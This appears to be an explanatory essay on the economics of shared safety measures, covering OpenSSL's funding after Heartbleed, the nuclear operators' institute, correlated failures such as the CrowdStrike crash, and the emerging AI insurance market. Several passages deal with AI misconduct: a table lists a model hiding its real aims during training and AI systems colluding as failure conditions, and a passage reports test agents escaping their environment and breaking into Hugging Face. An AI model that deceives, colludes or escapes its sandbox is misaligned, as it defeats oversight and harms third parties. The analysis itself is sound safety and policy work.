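Many companies build products on an AI model that they rent from a provider, so the provider's safety training is a shared safety technique. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one such provider and several competing companies. In one example, travel agencies' chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. This would damage the agency's reputation but not the provider's.

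The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each company separately, and each company decides how much further training to add using its own data. Finally, the companies compete for customers.

The provider's training makes the model safer for every company, but the provider gains only what it can recover in fees. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, charges by subscription, and has data that are less relevant than the companies' own, so that 100 of its examples are worth ten of theirs and 10,000 are worth a hundred. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider will use about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's total profit, as long as the companies still add some training themselves. Together, the companies would be willing to pay for more, but they have no way to do so because they negotiate fees separately.

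Companies tend to spend more on safety than would maximise industry profit. A safer model lowers a company's costs and wins it customers from its rivals, but the rivals' losses partly offset this gain across the industry. The companies' products may still be no safer than the public would want, because neither industry profit nor Tsoy's main measure of welfare includes the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

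Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards for either the provider or the companies would not reduce total investment in safety, although very strict standards could drive firms out of the market. A subsidy to the provider, funded by a tax on the firms that benefit, might solve the problem of missing payments.

The model is not based on data and excludes catastrophic risks. Its accident costs fall smoothly as firms add training data, on a curve with the same mathematical form as Gordon and Loeb's class I, so Willemson's objection that nobody has shown real systems follow such curves applies here too. In a catastrophe, most of the loss would probably fall on people who are neither providers nor customers. The companies would then have less reason to pay for safety, and the provider could recover even less of its value in fees. The model's finding that the provider underinvests would probably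 still hold, but competition might no longer make the companies spend heavily.

### OpenSSL and Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that other programs use to encrypt data they send over the internet. In April 2014, researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read private data from servers. It exposed between 24% and 55% of popular websites that used this kind of encryption, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020). More than a billion Android devices shipped that year with OpenSSL as their standard encryption library.

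The foundation that raised money for OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations. Its fundraiser, Steve Marquess, described the finances in a post that Zeus News carries. The foundation had never taken in more than $1m in a year, mostly from consulting, and about $100,000 of signed contracts were waiting because nobody was free to do the work. Customers nearly always paid for specific features, and almost none paid for reviewing code or improving security. The project had one full-time developer, and Marquess thought it needed at least six. (Walden says it had none.)

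Marquess points out that anyone could read the code and that companies and governments with huge resources relied on it, yet nobody reported the flaw for two years. We would expect this in the total-effort case, where each user hopes that others are looking. A free check by the automated scanner Coverity also seems to have lapsed. Coverity appears in the developers' notes until January 2009, and then not again until a month after Heartbleed.

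In the week after the news, about 200 people donated a total of $9,000. Large companies then pooled money, as the ten firms in the example should. Digital Trends lists 13 of them, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, that each promised $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9m in all, to the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for OpenSSL and similar projects. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

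Suppose another flaw like Heartbleed would cost users $500m in total. A fund of $1.3m a year then breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of such a flaw by about 0.26 percentage points. But a company that would lose $5m gains only $13,000 a year on average from that reduction, far less than a $100,000 contribution. Even large companies may have paid only because of the publicity after a disaster or worries about their reputation.

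Walden compared the project before and after:

| | Before Heartbleed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code per month | About 46 | About 169 |
| People who had contributed code | 51 | 554 (by the end of 2019) |
| Automated unit tests | 42 | 152 |
| Vulnerabilities reported per year | 4 | 30 in 2014–16, then 7 in 2017–19 |

Only 5 of the 91 vulnerabilities reported from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. Most of the others already existed before Heartbleed, so the count before 2014 was low mainly because few people were looking. The later vulnerabilities were also less severe on average. Walden can't separate the effect of the money from that of the publicity, which also brought in volunteers, and a single project has no control group. But the improvements lasted at least five years.

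The emergency funding did not last. OpenSSL (2023) reports that sponsorship varied too much from year to year to pay for staff. Since 2020 the project has earned most of its income from support contracts, and by 2023 just over 70 of them paid for eight full-time consultants. According to OpenSSL Corporation (2026), the project's commercial arm had 21 staff by the end of 2025 and did not rely on donations.

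Only customers who pay for a support contract get their questions answered, so they can't free-ride on it. Part of the money pays for work on the library that everyone uses. The drawback is that customers decide what to buy. Much of the demand has been for help with old versions and for certificates showing that the software meets the US government's encryption standard. Marquess complained in 2014 that this certification work took scarce developers away from improving the library.

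Most shared software has no such business behind it. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, spent $5.8m on 14 critical projects in 2025, an average of about $410,000 each, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Its monthly ranking of projects by how critical they are covers 500,000.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities faced a weakest-link problem after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. One company's reactor had melted down, and regulators required expensive changes at every company's plants. Another accident anywhere might have shut down the whole industry. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this situation.

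Nine months after the accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial power reactor in the United States belongs to it and pays dues. Teams of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them with the industry's chief executives, so a company with a poorly graded plant has to face other executives whose businesses it is endangering.

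In 1987, the federal regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a harsh assessment of its management, and the company's two most senior executives left within months. A voluntary body like INPO can apply that much pressure partly because the regulator can close a plant that ignores INPO's advice.

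In 1980, the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours it ran. By the early 2000s, the figure was zero or close to it. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator also tightened its rules in those years, and utilities had their own financial reasons to keep reactors running. Shutdowns are also frequent and fairly cheap, so having fewer of them is only weak evidence that a severe accident has become less likely.

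In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Both the regulator and INPO had been inspecting the plant for years.

INPO could still be a bargain. If membership costs $1m a year per reactor and an accident like Fukushima costs $166bn, INPO breaks even if it lowers each reactor's yearly chance of such an accident by 1 in 166,000. That is less than 2% of the historical rate of meltdowns, about 1 in 2,900 per reactor per year.

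The utilities had several advantages over the users of OpenSSL. There were only a few dozen of them, they could all see who was taking part, and an accident at any plant would hurt them all. OpenSSL had millions of users, most of whom did not know they were using it.

### When safeguards fail together

Sharing a technique also creates a risk, because a flaw in it affects all its users. The same problem arises within a single organisation that relies on several layers of protection. Suppose a severe failure occurs only when two safeguards both fail, and each fails in 1% of uses. If their failures are independent, both will fail in 1 use in 10,000.

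Now suppose that 10% of each safeguard's failures are common-cause failures, in which a single cause, such as a power cut or a mistaken assumption in both designs, disables both safeguards. These happen in 0.1% of uses. Each safeguard's remaining failures happen in 0.9% of uses and coincide in 0.0081%. Both safeguards therefore fail together in 0.108% of uses, or about 1 in 925, which is nearly eleven times the rate for independent safeguards.

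The second safeguard still makes a severe failure about nine times rarer than one safeguard would. A third would make it another hundred times rarer if it failed independently of the first two, but it lowers the rate by only 7% if the same causes disable it. Adding more safeguards that share those causes can't bring the rate below 0.1%, because they all fail together in that share of uses.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two American universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On a few inputs, as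 many as eight versions failed at once.

Different programmers made mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder than others, not because they had copied each other. A pair of versions still failed together much less often than a single version failed, so writing more than one helped. The programmers were students and the program was small, so the factor of ten may not apply to other software. But the experiment is strong evidence against assuming that two safeguards are independent just because different people built them.

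People can also become less careful when they know there is another safeguard. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) describes how a system with more redundancy can be less reliable because its operators free-ride on each other. Suppose one technician checking a release alone misses 1% of faults. If two technicians rely on each other and each starts to miss 12%, then 1.44% of faults will get past both, even if their mistakes are independent. The firm would then be paying twice as much for a check that misses more faults.

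### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of an attack, and many large organisations use it. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the machines could not start properly, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

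The crash came from a small mismatch: the update expected 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory outside its permitted area. CrowdStrike's tests had not used the twenty-first value in a way that would reveal the problem. Parametrix, a firm that insures against computer outages, estimated that the crash cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4bn.

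Each customer had bought a safeguard, and for most of them it may well have been worth its price. But any estimate of its value should have included the chance that the safeguard itself would fail, and fail everywhere at once. An airline whose check-in computers crash can usually send passengers to its competitors, but this is harder when their computers have crashed too. Insurers face a similar difficulty when one event leads many policyholders to claim at the same time.

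### Failure modes that AI alignment techniques share

AI companies also rely on layers of protection, so they need to know whether the same conditions would defeat several layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten safeguards, each with a 10% failure rate, would all fail once in 10 billion uses if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. They took seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and judged which of seven conditions could make each one fail.

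Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into how companies now train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and learning from AI feedback uses another model's ratings. Weak-to-strong training uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model. Debate, which is less developed, has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and changes those patterns.

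| Could this condition make the technique fail? | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept a safety tax | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model hides its real aims from early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude with each other | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
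| Training on a narrow bad task spreads bad behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging an answer isn't much easier than producing one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training carries over in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three techniques with a low safety tax have almost the same weaknesses, so using all three gives much less protection than three techniques with different weaknesses would. Debate and representation engineering share fewer weaknesses, and Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. The other two techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, avoid most of the seven conditions but have a high safety tax. Scientist AI is a proposal for systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems.

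The table records the judgement of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. They did not measure any failures, and their table and text are inconsistent on some of the entries for Scientist AI and iterated amplification. A "yes" means that a condition could defeat a technique. It does not indicate how likely the condition is or how often the technique would then fail, so two techniques with identical columns could fail at different times. To measure how much their failures overlap, a developer would have to test the techniques on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson did with their programs.

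### When is diversity worth more than a common standard?

For an organisation considering a second safeguard, the usual alternative is to improve the first. Suppose each safeguard fails 1% of the time. If they share 10% of their failures, adding the second gives nearly the same protection as making the first ten times more reliable. If they share half, adding the second only halves the rate of severe failures, and improving the first will often be cheaper. A less reliable safeguard can then be the better purchase if it fails independently of the first. One that fails 5% of the time would bring the joint failure rate down to 1 in 2,000, compared with about 1 in 200 for the one that shares half its failures.

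The choice is different for a group of organisations that each rely on one technique. Suppose the ten firms split into two groups of five, and each group develops its own version. Each firm now pays $0.54m a year instead of $0.42m, so the split costs the ten firms an extra $1.2m a year in total. Suppose also that each version has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a flaw that hits all its users at once. Splitting then doubles the average number of these events from one to two every 1,000 years, but each hits five firms instead of ten.

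If ten simultaneous failures cost exactly twice as much as five, the expected loss is the same either way, and the firms gain nothing from the $1.2m a year they spend on diversity. Diversity is worth buying only when simultaneous failures cost more than the same failures would separately, for example because customers have nowhere else to go or there aren't enough technicians to repair everything. In this case, ten failures at once would have to cost at least $1.2bn more than two separate sets of five to justify the spending. That is plausible for banks or hospitals, but much less so for firms whose customers could wait.

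Splitting up also means less effort goes into each version. Two libraries, each with half the funding and half the users, may both have more bugs than a single well-funded one. A common standard is therefore better for faults frequent enough that users find and report them, and the reason to have several versions is to guard against rare faults that would otherwise hit everyone before anyone noticed them.

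Alternative versions of a tool also have to differ enough that they don't share the same flaws. After Heartbleed, Google and the developers of the OpenBSD operating system each made their own version of OpenSSL, called BoringSSL and LibreSSL. In March 2022, researchers found that a malformed certificate could make OpenSSL loop forever, and both offshoots had inherited the bug. Neither offshoot had a flaw disclosed that November, which looked more serious, because it was in code OpenSSL had added after they split off.

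Staged releases provide some of the benefit of diversity without a second technique, because for a while different users run different versions. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of its customers first and stopped when their computers crashed, the $5.4bn loss would have been about $54m, assuming losses are proportional to the number of machines. But a staged release helps only with faults that are noticed quickly. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL for two years before anybody reported it, long enough for any staged release to finish. Only servers running older versions of OpenSSL or a different library were unaffected.

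## Can insurance make organisations pay for prevention?

Insurance lets an organisation pay a yearly premium instead of bearing a rare loss itself. As in Ehrlich and Becker's account, a safety technique can pay for itself every year if it lowers that premium. How well this works depends on how insurers set premiums and what they can find out about their customers.

### How insurers set a premium

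A premium has to cover the losses the insurer expects to pay, its expenses (such as salaries, commissions and inspections) and its cost of capital. An insurer keeps more money than it expects to pay out so that it can still pay claims in a bad year, and the investors who provide the extra money want a return for putting it at risk.

The firm in the worked example has a 1-in-500 chance each year of losing $2bn, so its expected loss is $4m a year. An insurer with no other customers would need about $2bn in capital to be sure it could pay the claim. If investors want an extra 5% a year for risking that money, the capital costs about $100m a year, 25 times the expected loss.

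Pooling makes this much cheaper. Suppose the insurer covers 1,000 such firms and their failures are independent. It will pay for two failures in an average year, and for more than six only about once in 220 years. To pay for six, it needs $12bn. It collects $4bn for expected losses, so investors must supply the other $8bn, at a cost of $400m a year. Each firm's premium is then $5m, made up of $4m for expected losses, $0.4m for investors' capital and $0.6m for expenses.

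Now suppose the losses have a heavier tail. Each firm has a 1-in-25,000 chance each year of losing $100bn, so its expected loss is still $4m a year. The insurer will have no claims in 96% of years, but it must be ready to pay $100bn in any year. Capital now costs $4.8m per firm, and the premium nearly doubles.

| What the insurer covers | Expected loss | Expenses | Cost of capital | Premium per firm |
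|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm that could lose $2bn | $4m | $0.6m | $100m | About $105m |
| 1,000 firms that could each lose $2bn | $4m | $0.6m | $0.4m | $5m |
| 1,000 firms that could each lose $100bn, but fifty times less often | $4m | $0.6m | $4.8m | $9.4m |

Pooling stops helping if losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1 or less and have no ceiling. A firm's equal share of the pooled losses is then more likely to exceed any given large amount than its own loss would be. This is one reason insurers limit how much each policy can pay.

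In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect the same problem in insurance for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They warn that premiums and capital requirements will be higher and harder to set unless somebody controls the most extreme risks. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells this kind of insurance.

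### Loss control

Suppose all 1,000 firms that could each lose $2bn buy the technique that halves the chance of a severe failure. The insurer now expects one failure a year and needs enough money to cover four in a bad year. The premium falls from $5m to $2.9m, so each firm saves $2.1m a year by spending $1.5m on the technique. A manager who looks back over ten years of accounts will see the lower premium beside the cost of the technique, and has no reason to cut the technique.

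For this to work, the insurer has to know which customers use the technique. Loss control means the inspections, standards and advice an insurer uses to reduce its customers' losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists some of the methods: an insurer can monitor its customers, charge careful ones less, refuse to cover those that don't meet a standard, make customers pay the first part of any loss, and reject a claim if the customer broke the terms of the policy. Insurers also pay for safety research and lobby governments for stricter rules.

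An insurer's claims can also show which precautions are missing. In the 1980s, American anaesthetists began studying insurers' files on malpractice claims. They found that many patients had died or suffered brain damage because nobody noticed in time that they weren't getting enough oxygen, and that better monitoring could have prevented much of this. No single hospital would have had enough of these cases to see the pattern.

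Insurers can also partly solve the free-riding problem. In the earlier example of ten firms that could share a technique, an insurer that covered all ten could pay the whole $4.2m a year and save $10m in claims. But if the technique is easy to copy, a rival insurer's customers can use it too, which gives insurers a reason to free-ride on each other. Insurers have therefore often paid for safety research jointly.

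### Firms that can cause more harm than they could pay for

Because of limited liability, the owners of a firm worth $500m gain only $0.5m of the $2m a year that the technique saves, so they won't pay $1.5m for it. They also won't choose to insure the full $2bn loss, because the premium would be $5m a year and their own expected loss is only $1m. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, because a court can't collect more than the firm has.

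The main economic argument for compulsory insurance is that it makes a firm's premium reflect the harm to everyone. If the firm has to insure the whole $2bn to operate, buying the technique lowers its premium by about $2m a year, so the firm will choose to buy it.

Required cover has this effect only if it is large. With $300m of cover, the technique would lower the firm's premium by about $0.3m a year. The owners also gain $0.5m from protecting their own money, so the total benefit is $0.8m, well short of the price. The firm would need about $1bn of cover for the technique to be worth $1.5m to it.

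Compulsory cover without effective loss control can make firms less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. A fully insured firm gains nothing from prevention if its insurer can't see what it does, whereas without insurance it would at least have gained $0.5m a year.

Some advocates of compulsory insurance would also change the law on who has to pay. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and strict liability for some harms from AI, so that a company would have to pay for those harms even if it hadn't been careless.

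The biggest AI developers are less clearly judgment-proof. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic's value was expected to top $1 trillion when it went public. The owners of a company that large would bear all of a $2bn loss, or even a $100bn one, although a disaster would probably also reduce the company's value just when it had to pay. Limited liability matters much more for small companies that build products on other companies' models, and for the very largest disasters.

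### Underwriters Laboratories

In 1894, American insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to deal with fires caused by new electrical equipment. UL tested products against safety standards and put its mark on those that passed. Trout and colleagues describe how insurers came to use the mark to decide whether they could cover a building, and how lawmakers later wrote the mark into law.

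UL testing was a shared safety technique with a good funding model. One test served every buyer of a product, and a manufacturer couldn't free-ride because it had to submit its own product to get the mark. Electrical fires were also common enough for insurers to learn from claims which faults mattered. It is difficult to say how many fires UL prevented, since building rules and fire brigades improved over the same decades.

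The evidence from workplace injuries has the same weakness. Trout and colleagues report that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after American states clarified when employers were liable and required them to insure their workers. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, but machinery was also improving.

### Nuclear insurance

Severe nuclear accidents are much rarer than electrical fires. In the 1950s, private insurers offered American nuclear operators only $60m of liability cover per reactor, so Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act of 1957 to add government cover on top. Today each operator buys $500m of private cover. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $158m for each of its reactors, which would raise roughly $15bn. Beyond that, operators are not liable under the Act, and Congress decides how to compensate anyone still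 unpaid.

An operator owes the same $158m per reactor whether the accident happens at its own plant or at another operator's. This gives it little extra financial reason to make its own plant safer, but a strong reason to make sure other operators are careful. The nuclear operators' institute, INPO, acts on that interest by inspecting plants. A mutual insurer, owned by its customers, covers damage to the plants themselves. It takes INPO's grades into account when setting premiums, so a badly run plant can cost its owner more each year even without an accident.

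This is probably the best precedent for insuring rare disasters, but the results are weaker evidence than they seem. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years of operation. Even at the historical world rate of about one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, the chance of having no meltdowns over that period would have been about one in five. Price–Anderson has also never faced a very large claim. Insurers paid about $71m after Three Mile Island, whereas Hakner put the total cost of Fukushima at $166bn, more than ten times what the two layers would provide.

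### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance began in the late 1990s and took about twenty years to become an ordinary product. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises the evidence that it did little for security. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that insurers had competed by offering lower prices and broader cover rather than by demanding better security. Insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By routinely reimbursing ransoms, they may also have helped to finance the criminals attacking their customers.

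CSIS accepts this account but argues that it strengthens the case for building a better system for AI. In its view, cyber insurers could not see inside their customers' systems, never systematically pooled their incident data, and never agreed on standards that an auditor could check. But in the same study, CSIS claims that insurers' requirements largely determined companies' cybersecurity practices, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that these requirements were shallow and inconsistently enforced.

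A fire insurer can inspect a building's wiring, which will probably be the same next year. A company's computer security can change every week, and so can attackers' methods. AI insurance is closer to cyber insurance in this respect.

### The AI insurance market in late 2026

Most companies' insurance policies predate generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). They neither promise to pay for losses caused by AI nor exclude them, an arrangement insurers call silent cover. Trout and colleagues class more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as silent. An insurer that hasn't priced a risk can't offer a discount for reducing it, so silent cover gives companies no incentive to prevent these losses.

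Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks instead. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, insurers had filed 2,369 of these exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026.

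Insurers have so far withdrawn less cover than these filings suggest, because the filings only show what insurers may do. AIG, for example, obtained permission to use an exclusion but said it had no plans to do so. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited, and advises companies to worry more about older exclusions that could also apply to AI. Verisk is considering a further exclusion for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to insurers to object to AI exclusions and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

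Some insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI, usually with limits of $25m to $50m per customer. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models has a $50m limit. Cowbell, an American cyber insurer, has announced a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents. According to National Law Review, it covers losses when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, and goes on sale on 1 January 2027.

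These limits are too low to make anyone pay much to prevent severe failures. If the technique lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.001, an insurer that can lose at most $50m saves only $50,000 a year in expected claims. It can't offer a discount anywhere near the technique's $1.5m price, however good its inspections are.

The largest developers have more cover, but it is still small compared with what they might owe. OpenAI had reportedly arranged up to $300m in cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, although Semafor notes that sources disputed the figure. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5bn, five times that amount, to settle a copyright case, and some of the money was to come from its own funds.

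Anthropic filed the documents for its share offering on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. In them, it warns that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review also quotes Anthropic as warning that it might be unable to get some kinds of cover at a reasonable price, or at all. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings don't show how likely a catastrophe is. But they are consistent with what brokers and insurers say about their own limits.

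*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026 by RAND, an American research institute, examined AI incidents, lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. It describes a mismatch between businesses' rapid adoption of AI and the fragmented market for insuring it. Most recorded incidents involved misinformation, and the lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. Insurers can learn to price those losses because there are many of them, but can learn much less from them about rare, severe failures, which may have different causes. The study also identified five ways AI could cause losses to build up across several kinds of insurance at once.

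In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *When AI Goes Rogue*, published by the law firm Stewarts in December 2026, concludes that the victim's cyber insurance may well pay after such an attack, because typical policies cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. The company that runs the agents is less likely to be covered. Its cyber policy may not cover damage to others, and its professional liability policy will generally pay only if somebody shows that the company itself did something wrong. The insurer that pays may therefore have no influence over the company that could have prevented the attack.

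### Can insurers judge an AI system's risk?

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but they have few for AI. The losses CSIS lists all came from AI systems producing false content or from legal claims about AI. They range from 812 Canadian dollars for an airline's chatbot to $1.5bn for Anthropic, so the average depends almost entirely on whether the largest loss is included. Incident databases don't solve this problem. The economist Martin Eling found that reported cases grew by about 30% to 62% a year, depending on the database. He warns, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, that these figures also reflect more reporting and wider use of AI.

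Waiting for more claims may not help insurers much. If each of an insurer's 1,000 customers had a 1-in-500 chance of a severe failure each year, the insurer would expect ten such failures in five years. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, it would expect five. That difference is large enough to begin to tell the two rates apart. But Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months. That would be fifteen doublings in five years, so the earliest claims would come from systems very different from those the insurer was then pricing.

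One proposal is that insurers rely on tests of the AI system and update prices as results change. AIUC already requires its customers to pass an audit, with tests by outside assessors every quarter. Munich Re agrees a target error rate with its customer and pays if the system does worse. This arrangement suits errors that happen often enough to count, but insurers can't use such tests to work out how often a dangerous output would lead to a disaster.

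Both CSIS and Trout and colleagues recommend a shared incident database modelled on NASA's for aviation. Pilots report near misses to NASA because the reports are anonymous and give them some protection from punishment. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers make good regulators, also want standardised incident data, but think governments should make reporting compulsory.

Insurance can discourage people from reporting problems. Hindustan Times reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could cite a safety problem reported inside a company to deny its executives cover against lawsuits. Executives might then take such problems more seriously, or prefer that nobody write them down.

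### Two views from the same author

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout and colleagues, suggests that companies could have billions of dollars of insurance that explicitly covers AI by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards, testing and catastrophe models. It argues that insurers have a direct interest in finding and spreading good practices because they pay for the failures. The report has 37 authors, including people from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers, but only Trout vouches for all of its claims.

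Trout is more cautious in his 2025 paper, which examines when insurance reduces harm by more than moral hazard increases it. He finds much less potential for this with small risks and with accidents that harm a product's own users. Companies already have other reasons to prevent those, since unhappy customers leave. He expects insurance to help most when a catastrophe would hurt people who aren't customers, because competition does little to protect them and managers are most likely to underestimate the danger.

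Together, the two works suggest that the insurance market now developing may be less useful for safety than one covering catastrophes. Most AI policies cover the everyday mistakes of chatbots and agents, which companies already have good reasons to pay for. In 2025, Trout proposed that the government require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He doesn't expect this to happen without a legal requirement, and he thinks a broad requirement with lax conditions would be worse than a narrow, strict one. AIUC didn't fund the paper, but Trout worked there, so the later report isn't independent support for it. Both works rely on theory and historical cases, and neither tests whether AI insurance has reduced harm.

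Trout's proposal also tries to stop insurers from winning customers by asking less of them. Suppose an insurer covers 50 firms that each have a 1-in-500 yearly chance of a $2bn loss, and wins their business by charging half the fair price and skipping inspections. It has a 61% chance of going five years without a claim. During that time, it will look better run than its careful competitors and will probably take customers from them.

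To avoid this, Trout proposes a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. Developers couldn't leave for a more lenient insurer, and each member would have a reason to want the others inspected. But a monopoly is under less pressure to keep its prices down, and members might agree to inspect each other less strictly. Members would also have to share safety information without using the mutual to limit competition in other ways.

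He would not let developers meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and uses only to insure itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives. A captive can help a company set money aside, but the money still belongs to the same owners. It doesn't bring in an outsider who would lose money if the company were careless.

### Thousands of claims from one model's fault

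The premium calculation above assumed that 1,000 firms fail independently. Suppose instead that they rely on the same few AI models, so that failures come 50 at a time, once every 25 years on average. Each firm's chance of a failure is still 1 in 500 a year and its expected loss is still $4m, but the insurer must now be ready to pay $100bn at once. The premium rises from $5m to $9.4m, the same premium as when each firm could lose $100bn alone.

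Trout and colleagues report that three providers' models account for over 80% of business use. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon as saying that insurers can't afford a mistake by one provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. CSIS argues that cyber insurers had an easier task because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others using the same software. The difference is one of degree, because the CrowdStrike crash showed that ordinary software can also fail at many companies at once.

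Insurers can protect themselves by excluding losses caused by a fault in the provider's model. Trout and colleagues recommend this for now. The exclusion would make policies cheaper and easier to sell, but would also remove the insurer's reason to care about the faults that could do the most damage.

The provider also has limited reason to care about its customers' losses. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard contract caps its liability to a business customer at the fees paid over the previous twelve months, and that other providers offer similar terms, with exceptions for some copyright claims. If a company that pays $100,000 a year loses $5m because of a fault in the model, it can recover at most 2% of its loss under such a contract. If its own insurance excludes the fault, it bears the other 98%, although only the provider could have corrected the model.

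Insuring the provider would put the cost of failures on the company that can reduce it. One inspection of a model could then protect thousands of businesses, much as one UL test of a lamp design protected everyone who bought that lamp. But the provider's insurer would carry all the correlated losses on one policy, so it would need far more capital than the market now offers.

### Mutuals and state backstops

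Trout and colleagues think private insurers could manage a catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. Catastrophe bonds could add to that capacity. Investors in these bonds receive high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so they bear part of the loss instead of insurers. Most proposals rely on governments for anything much larger.

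Governments have intervened in insurance markets before. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, which held up construction projects and disrupted aviation. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, under which the federal government pays part of the losses from a very large attack. Britain had set up a similar scheme, Pool Re, in 1993 after bombings in London.

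A free government guarantee gives firms and their insurers less reason to prevent disasters. Suppose a government pays all losses above $500m. A technique that lowers the yearly chance of a $2bn loss by 0.001 is then worth only $0.5m a year to the firm and its insurer, the same as to the owners of a firm worth $500m. Trout and colleagues regard the American terrorism scheme as a subsidy in practice, and cite evidence that it has made people less careful. A government can reduce this problem by charging for its guarantee, as Britain does with Pool Re, but it then has to estimate the same unknown probabilities as a private insurer.

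CSIS prefers a scheme modelled on Price–Anderson, in which private insurance pays first, then the whole industry, then the public. Suppose ten firms each carry the first $500m of any loss they cause and split the rest equally. If one firm causes a $2bn disaster, it pays $650m and the other nine pay $150m each. The technique is then worth $0.65m a year to the firm that would use it and $1.35m a year to the other nine combined. The firm still wouldn't choose to pay $1.5m for it, but the technique is worth $2m to the ten together, so they have good reason to insist on it. A mutual would therefore need the power to require safety techniques, as well as to collect money after an accident.

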